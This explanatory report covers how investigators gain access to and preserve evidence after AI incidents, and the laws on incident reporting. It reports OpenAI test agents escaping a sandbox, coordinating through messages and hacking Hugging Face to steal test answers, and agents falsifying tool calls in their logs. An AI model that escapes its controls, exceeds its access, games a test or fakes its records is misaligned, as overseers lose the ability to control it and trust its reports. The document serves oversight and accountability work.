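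When several agents work together, investigators also need the messages between them. The harm may come from how the agents' actions combine, even if each agent does roughly what its designers expected. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills found a way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, so an agent's transcript could show that it followed an instruction but not where the instruction came from. The investigators had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

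They also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, all in small and obvious experiments. That is a good reason to compare an agent's log with a record that the agent can't alter, such as the log of the server it contacted.

### How much access is enough

A transcript is enough to establish what the system said or did, provided nobody disputes that it is complete. It can show whether a chatbot gave someone the number of a crisis line, or whether an agent asked before it deleted a file. In the Raine case, the messages should settle whether ChatGPT gave the information about suicide methods that the parents allege it gave. They can't show whether OpenAI had changed the model or its instructions in a way that made such an answer more likely.

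Ezell and colleagues accept that access to the model itself will not always be warranted, but say that the severity of an incident could justify it. This is a sensible test if severity includes the number of people exposed as well as the harm to any one of them. It also helps to ask what the additional records would change. An insurer paying for one mistaken purchase has little use for the training data. After a death, it can matter a great deal whether the fault came from the system prompt or the training, because a company can rewrite a prompt quickly, while a fault from training may affect every product built on the model.

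More access does not always give a better answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by training small detection programs for three tasks, varying how much of a model's internals each program could access, how many examples it had and how large it was.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Making more queries helped with this much more than seeing the model's internals. This makes sense because the difference is in the model's outputs, and anyone can measure it by collecting enough of them.

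Another task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The program did no better than guessing when it saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction, however many examples it had. It improved only when the researchers let it see more of the model's internals. An investigator who suspects that a company's answers don't come from the system under investigation may therefore be unable to prove it from the answers alone. The models in this test were tiny, with five input values each, so the result is better evidence of the difficulty than of how well the method would work on a chatbot.

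For the third task, Goyal and colleagues had the program detect lies by four large language models. They scored it by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the program could see | Transcripts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer of internal activations | 100 | 0.92 |
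| The same, plus one layer of internal activations | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer near the output brought almost all the benefit, and deeper layers added very little on average. A company that refuses to give access to the whole model could therefore offer limited access and many more transcripts, and an investigator might lose little. Goyal and colleagues describe this as an exchange rate that gives the company and the investigator room to negotiate.

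But the rate may not hold for a new kind of failure. Even with full access and the most data, the program's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, and for some of them more access lowered the score. An investigator of an unfamiliar incident will rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the same fault. Investigators can use the study to decide what to ask for, but not to determine how much access a particular death or crisis requires.

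### Objections to access, and safer ways to give it

Companies have reasonable objections to giving outsiders deep access. Complete logs are expensive to store and contain people's private conversations. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and training methods are valuable trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an attacker might deliberately cause an incident so that the report would expose a competitor's secrets.

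They propose separating what a company records from what it discloses. A company can log everything an investigation might need, let a few investigators see it under strict conditions, and publish much less. This addresses most of the worry about publication, but the company still has to store the logs securely, and investigators still need a way to see them.

Investigators can examine sensitive material without taking a copy away. Ezell and colleagues recommend access on the company's premises, or custom interfaces that let investigators examine parts of a model with technical support. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests a clean room, which is a controlled viewing environment, for the most sensitive technical records. The company can also monitor each session and limit its length and the number of queries, which makes large-scale copying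 difficult. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, limited access of this kind to the reasoning traces of its o3 and o4-mini models.

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of on-site access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026 and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI also let them use its model GPT-5.6 Sol without charge to search the records, which took roughly $400,000 worth of computing. An investigator without such help could hardly have read all the transcripts, since there were more than a thousand and many were millions of words or word fragments long.

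The company's choice of records mattered at least as much as the amount. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that helped plan an attack but didn't carry it out. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any investigator who depends on a company's selection could use the same check, provided the sample comes from a second source, such as the message board in this case.

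The investigators also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and, by its own account, barred even its own researchers from using it. They could request further data but not fetch it directly from OpenAI's systems. The seven questions they had agreed to answer did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own inquiry found evidence on that question. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools failed, and some had received rewards for it. Outsiders could see what the agents did from the transcripts, but they had to rely on OpenAI for a possible reason why.

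OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Goyal and colleagues treat the narrow terms as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority outside investigators should have.

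Investigators sometimes work from much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to an internal report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. They state all of this at the top of the review, so readers can consider it before they reach the conclusions.

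## Preserving the evidence before it changes or disappears

Evidence of an AI incident can last anywhere from less than a second to years. Investigators have to decide what to save first, usually before they know what caused the harm. The rule of starting with whatever will disappear soonest is called the order of volatility. For AI systems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order with nine layers, from the most fleeting to the most stable.

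| Layer | What it holds | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The numbers a model is computing at that moment, on the chips that run it | The next request, or a later step of the same one |
| Assembled context window | Everything the model received: system prompt, user's words, retrieved documents | The end of the request, unless the company logs it |
| Network and tool traffic | Messages in transit, including an agent's calls to its tools | Delivery, unless someone is capturing the traffic |
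| Host memory | The working state of the software around the model | A restart, or new data in the same memory |
| Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled each one | Scheduled deletion, if the company logged anything at all |
| Document store | The files in which the system looks things up | Edits, additions and re-indexing |
| Agent traces and memory | A saved record of the agent's actions, and its notes for later | Deletion or later entries; some systems never save them |
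| Weights and checkpoints | The model, and copies saved during training | A decision to delete them |
| Training records | The data and methods that produced the model | A decision to delete them |

Current tools can recover almost nothing from accelerator memory after an incident. The context window is easier to save and often more useful. A chat exported by a user normally includes the user's messages and the replies, but not the system prompt or the documents that the scaffold added. An investigator who has only the export may therefore lack the instruction that caused a reply.

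Investigators should adjust the table's order to suit the system they are investigating. If staff edit a document store every hour, investigators should copy it before a log that the company keeps for 30 days, even though the table lists the log first.

A bereaved family can save the messages on a phone, and a company that deploys a chatbot can save its logs and documents. Usually only the developer can save the model's weights and training records, which last longest and may best explain why it answered as it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this mismatch between how long evidence lasts and who can reach it the volatility-reachability inversion.

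A model's weights do not degrade during a legal dispute over who may see them, so someone without access can ask the developer to keep them now and ask to examine them later.

### What the main developers keep

Developers delete conversations on a schedule, which gives investigators their tightest deadlines. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but only for certain systems. The ChatGPT periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the Anthropic periods come from its *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The periods for Google's Gemini come from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks privacy policies, and the legal site Terms.Law (2026). An API lets other companies' software use a model.

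| Service | How long a conversation lasts | If the user deletes it | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes it; up to 30 days for temporary chats | Gone within 30 days | Chats needed for security or legal reasons; files saved separately |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes it | Gone within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking the rules, up to 2 years; chats the user gave feedback on, 5 years |
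| Claude, through the API | Up to 30 days | Does not apply | Flagged content, up to 2 years |
| Gemini apps | 18 months by default, or 3 if the user chooses; 72 hours with activity saving off | Gone, except chats that human reviewers have seen | Reviewed chats, up to 3 years |

Because of these retention periods, how much of a conversation survives depends on how the person reached the model. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for eight months and deletes nothing leaves a record of all eight months. If the same person used a companion app built on Claude's API, Anthropic would normally have only the last 30 days, and older messages would exist only if the app's maker had kept them.

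A long retention period doesn't always help an investigator. If the user allows it, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years to train models, but in a form that no longer identifies the user. Google (2025) says it stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account. In both cases the text may survive but be hard to trace to a user. Anthropic also keeps the scores from its automatic safety checks for up to seven years, but the flagged messages for only up to two. An investigator who arrives in the third year might learn that the software rated a conversation as dangerous, but not what anyone wrote.

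OpenAI says that neither the user nor its support staff can restore a deleted chat. A relative who deletes chats from a dead person's account, or closes the account, may unknowingly start the 30-day period before permanent deletion. Files are worth checking separately, because a file saved to a ChatGPT library remains there after the user deletes the chat, but some temporary files in business accounts can expire after 48 hours.

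Under a zero data retention agreement, a developer stores nothing for a business customer, with some exceptions. OpenAI excludes these customers' content from its abuse-detection logs, but some features may still store data they need to work. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. For most incidents under such an agreement, investigators should still send the first request to preserve records to the customer.

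Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, requires 30 days of retention for the company's most capable class of models, even for customers that previously had zero retention. The rule is meant to help detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, but it also helps investigators. If the customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the records stay in that cloud, so an investigator who writes only to Anthropic may miss them.

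Employers also control much of the evidence. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI changed its business terms in May 2026 so that a customer's administrators can view, export and delete any employee's conversations. An investigator can therefore get workplace chats from the employer without OpenAI's help, but the employer can also delete them. OpenAI also reserved the right to keep deleted chats beyond 30 days if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

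### The first days

The following steps are for someone who starts with little more than an account, a device or a report of harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise first collecting the most volatile evidence within reach, however useful the more durable evidence might be. In practice, several people should work on these steps at the same time.

1. Send a preservation demand. This is a letter that asks a company to stop deleting specified records. It should go to the developer, the deployer and any firm whose tools an agent used. Give the account, the dates and the time zone, and list the records by name, including the full model inputs, safety flags, version history and weights. Ask for written confirmation. A letter does not bind a company as a court order does, but the company can hardly say later that it did not know the records mattered.

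2. Record the version and settings. Photograph the model name, the app version, any custom instructions and whether memory is on, and note the time. The developer may update the model the next day without telling anyone.

3. Export the user's own copy of the conversations before anyone deletes a chat or closes the account. Nobody should test the chatbot from that account, because new messages can change what it remembers about the user.

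4. Copy devices before switching them on. A forensic copy reproduces everything on a chip or disk, including files that the device has marked for deletion but not yet overwritten. Starting the device can install updates over those files. A phone that is already on is harder, since switching it off may lock it, and an examiner should decide what to do.

5. Hash and log every item. Compute the hash as soon as the copy exists, start the chain of custody at the same time, and work only on copies.

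6. Freeze document stores and agent memory. The deployer should save a dated copy of both, along with the configuration, and pause scheduled tasks that would change them. This copy shows the system when someone made it, which may be weeks after the incident, so ask for earlier backups and the history of changes too.

Preserving evidence can conflict with safety, because a company shouldn't leave a dangerous agent running so that investigators can study it. The company can usually stop the agent and copy its state before fixing the fault, since fixing it first may destroy the evidence of what the fault was.

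If a car is involved, someone also has to stop the insurer from scrapping it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson describes cases in which an insurer had sold the wreck and its parts were "strewn all over North America". The vehicle-safety researcher Koopman adds that Tesla's main computer contains a small memory card whose data can go back to the day of purchase. He advises owners to let nobody touch the computer and to document who holds the card.

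### Tying an answer to the version that gave it

An investigator with a perfect transcript may still not know which system produced it. The developer can change the weights, the system prompt or the safety filters without changing the model's name, and the software may route different requests to different models. If an investigator asks the same question a month later and gets a harmless answer, the original response may have been a rare one, or the company may have since fixed the system.

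Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, which would tie a reply to the model, its settings, the state of the document store and the conditions under which the system ran. A company might, for example, hash each of these parts and sign a record of the hashes whenever the model answers. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the weights. Years later, an investigator could check whether the model the company hands over matches the record.

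No standard mechanism currently verifies which version of an AI system was running. Investigators must rely on the company for the accuracy of the version label a system reports. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to record events automatically, which suggests a need for attestation, but it does not define an attestation mechanism. Companies have little reason to adopt one voluntarily, as they would bear the cost and the records might later be used against them.

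A signed record would prove what the company recorded at the time, but not that the recorded model produced the reply, unless someone else could check the machines. It also would not make the model's answers repeatable. Developers can already hash and sign weights and datasets, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention fingerprinting methods that help show whether one model derives from another. Both methods are useful if a developer hands over an old model and the other side doubts that it is the right one.

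All of this assumes the old model still exists. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This helps investigators, but keeping the weights doesn't mean letting outsiders run them. To recreate the product, an investigator also needs the system prompt, the scaffold, the filters and any information the product had stored about the user. A preservation demand should therefore list each of these separately, even when the developer has promised to keep the model.

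### Benavides v. Tesla

In one case, a company said for more than a year that it did not have the main data file from a fatal crash. The other side then found the file on a computer from the car, along with proof that the company had received it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that controls speed and steering but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It struck a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

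After a serious crash, a Tesla packs its camera video and other data into a single "snapshot" file and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make a video of what the car detected and planned to do. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that McGee's car sent its snapshot almost immediately and received an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas.

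The police never obtained the snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* draws on the trial transcripts and strongly favours the plaintiffs. It quotes the police investigator's testimony that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and told him what to write in a letter instead. Tesla then sent him records that did not include the snapshot. In June 2019 the investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

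The Benavides family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. From May 2023 they asked Tesla for the crash data and video. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives Tesla's account of its search. Its staff found some camera footage and logs but no snapshot. They had searched for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and when they found neither, they concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

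In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker who goes by greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. After the two sides agreed on terms, he worked from a forensic copy and found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

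According to Electrek, the recovered records included the file's name, its hash and its location on Tesla's servers. These details let the plaintiffs request that specific file, and Tesla produced it. Tesla's server logs showed that the file had been on the servers since 9:16 p.m. Florida time, about two minutes after the collision.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the snapshot by steering the police away from it, trying to delete the copy on its servers and later trying to overwrite the one in the car. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server copy. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that the company had been "clumsy", but told the jury it would never have hidden the data, because the data helped its case by showing that McGee had time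 to react.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled on this in April 2025, before the trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but the evidence did not persuade her that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Her ruling deserves more weight than either side's account because she had reviewed both sides' testimony and arguments. She also noted that the standard for proving bad faith is exceptionally high, so a failure to meet it doesn't prove that Tesla's explanation was complete.

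Both sides used the recovered data. In the plaintiffs' video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came less than two seconds before impact. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have stopped, while the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending.

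On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, reports that the jury set the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had nothing to do with whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against the company. It pointed out that Bloom had found no cover-up and had ruled the data dispute irrelevant to punitive damages, but only after the jury had heard about it. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of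 Commerce (2026), which has also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

It is hard to tell how much the missing file influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the missing file probably had a significant impact. Koopman and Nelson instead emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

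Investigators who hear that a company has no record should ask which systems it searched and which identifiers it used. Tesla says its mistaken answer came from two failed searches of an index. The plaintiffs could prove the answer wrong only because the police had kept the computers and nobody had overwritten the file. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A chatbot's model runs on the company's servers, so the user's device would not usually hold a second copy of the system's internal records.

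## What the law requires companies to record, report and hand over

The law can require a company to keep records, to report an incident to an authority, or to give investigators access to its records and systems. These duties are separate, so a company may have to report an incident within 15 days but have logged nothing useful about it. It may also have to keep logs for six months without having to show them to a bereaved family. The EU's AI Act contains all three, but lawmakers have postponed much of it.

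| Law or order | Duty | Who has it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Keep logs | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Disputable; probably starts on the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Report | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
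| AI Act, Articles 74 and 75a | Give access | Companies under investigation by an authority | In force, though many of the rules it helps enforce are not |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Give access | Makers of products, including software, when someone sues | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Report | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
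| New York's RAISE Act | Report | Developers of the largest models | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Report | Developers of the largest models | Enacted; check the start date before relying on it |
| US car-safety regulator's standing order | Report | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Issued 2021, amended June 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | Give access | Companies that receive one | Under way |
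| FRONTIER Act | Report | Developers of the largest models | A bill, introduced July 2026 |

### Logs and incident reports in the European Union

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A general chatbot doesn't obviously belong to either group, and driverless cars come under the EU's vehicle-approval rules instead. The logging rules probably would not have covered the Austin school bus passing or Adam Raine's death if they had happened in the EU.

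Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name. If an insurer builds a customer chatbot on an OpenAI model, the insurer may be the chatbot's provider, while OpenAI is the model's provider. An investigator should identify the provider of each system and model before sending any request.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for deployers.

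Six months is much longer than the 30 days Anthropic normally keeps business customers' conversations, but it can still be too short. Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months, so under a six-month rule a company could have deleted his first messages before he died. The Act requires a log of events rather than a full record of the model's inputs and outputs, so a provider might comply without saving the exact system prompt behind each answer.

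The official text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Providers have at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a critical-infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. A provider must report sooner if it has already established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

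The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps outside investigators, but the provider does not need permission to make the change, and the rule does not expressly require the provider to save a copy of the system first. An authority that receives such a notice should ask for a copy the same day.

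Deployers have a smaller role in reporting. The appliedAI Institute explains that they must tell the provider about a serious incident first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If they can't reach the provider, they take on the reporting duty in Article 73. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a provider would normally report an injury under the medical device rules.

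### What the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because companies had no agreed technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and that the first standard appeared only that October.

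The amendment postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and require logs, but not the chapter that contains Article 73, so on a literal reading incident reporting began on 2 August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too. That is probably the better reading, so investigators may not find an Article 73 report from before those dates. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which introduced draft guidance on reporting, gives August 2026 as the start, but it predates the postponement.

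If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Copies sold later are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", already have a separate duty under Article 55. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission could enforce this duty from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, also lists updates every four weeks, a final report within 60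 days of the incident's resolution, and five years' retention of the documents. The harms it lists are mental as well as physical. This is the EU reporting duty most likely to apply to a death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot, though the developer would first have to learn of the death.

### Access for authorities and for people who sue

National authorities that supervise high-risk systems are entitled to full access to the provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows access to source code only if the authority needs it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has already tried tests and audits based on the documents and data or found them insufficient. Article 74 does not mention model weights. An authority could receive all the source code and still be unable to run the model,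 because the code does not include the weights.

The AI Office has broader powers over some systems. The European Union's 2026 amendment puts it in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would normally include ChatGPT, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system, to explain the system, and to keep any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The power to order a company to keep data is probably the most useful in the first days after an incident, when the company may still be deleting logs on schedule.

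The AI Office can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. Many developers keep their main offices and staff in the United States. The Office can still put pressure on them through fines and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Companies must answer a request for information if the Office makes it by formal decision. They do not have to answer an informal request, but they can face a fine if they answer and mislead the Office.

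Authorities may use what they collect under these powers only to enforce the AI Act. Someone injured by a system can file a complaint, which may prompt an investigation, but cannot expect to receive the file for a lawsuit. The Office publishes its final decisions while protecting confidential material.

For people who sue, the new Product Liability Directive is likely to matter more. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

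If a company refuses such an order, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a relevant safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes a case excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

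This would help in a case like the hypothetical fraudulent-product assistant, where only the model's developer could examine the training data. The claimant could win without identifying the planted examples. But claims about older products stay under the old rules. If an online service changes every few weeks, the two sides may well disagree about when the product reached the market.

### State and federal duties in the United States

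California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, all three define a critical safety incident identically. There are four kinds:

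- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in circumstances that show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

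Under SB 53, a developer must report a qualifying event to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report. The California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. SB 53 does not require a company to keep activity logs for investigators or to let them in.

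A single death after conversations with a chatbot would probably not meet the definition, because no weights were stolen, the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a harmful answer does not necessarily mean that anyone lost control of the chatbot. The definition covers the large-scale disasters that legislators had in mind but leaves out most of the harms for which families are suing.

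Driverless cars have their own reporting system. Under NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require Waymo to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

Regulators can also demand records under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in summer 2026. The subpoenas covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices in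 almost any industry, so it did not need an AI incident law to do this. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a short incident report contains, but only from records that still exist, and the FTC may never publish what it finds. People who sue have to ask a court for chat records themselves.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of the state definition. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke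 into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the breach. It clearly was not one of the first three kinds of incident, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the financial damage was limited. To count as the fourth kind, it must satisfy all of several elements.

**Deception of the developer.** The statute requires "deceptive techniques" that served to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Escaping restrictions is not deceptive in itself, and public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. If there was deception, the subversion requirement is probably met, because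 breaking out of the sandbox defeated a control.

**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The breach happened during a test meant to elicit hacking. As far as outsiders know, though, OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of set targets inside the sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. They seem right, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by describing its test broadly enough.

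Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and a break-in with limited losses is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. There is a reasonable argument that the incident satisfies this element, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did the first and arguably the second. But the damage was far below the scale in the definition, and one such incident can't easily show how likely a much larger one has become.

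OpenAI could therefore have reasonably argued either that the event qualified for reporting or that it didn't. Such ambiguity seriously weakens a reporting law, because the company first decides whether an event qualifies, and an authority that never receives a report has little reason to question that decision. To judge whether the agents deceived anyone, an official would need their transcripts and reasoning traces. The official would not have these before the company filed a report, and might well not have them afterward.

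The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced two days after OpenAI's statement, would make the question easier to answer. It would require a developer to file a report within 72 hours of losing control of a model, whether or not anyone comes to harm. An escape from a sandbox probably counts, although the bill could define loss of control more clearly. The bill would also override the incident-reporting parts of the three state laws. But it requires a report to include little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether the event involved internal use. It leaves further details to later regulations and gives officials no power to subpoena the records behind the report. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

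### What outsiders still could not learn

OpenAI published a summary voluntarily, so the public knew more than a minimal SB 53 report would have contained. Arnold and Llerena list what remained unknown in the following days, partly drawing on questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. The main gaps were these:

- how secure the sandbox was, and so how much skill it took to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had, and whether these pushed them towards breaking out;
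- how the models and their safeguards differed from those available to the public;
- when OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took to stop it and how hard that was;
- how soon it told the companies affected;
- whether it had seen similar behaviour before;
- whether any harm was continuing, and under what safeguards OpenAI would restart the models.

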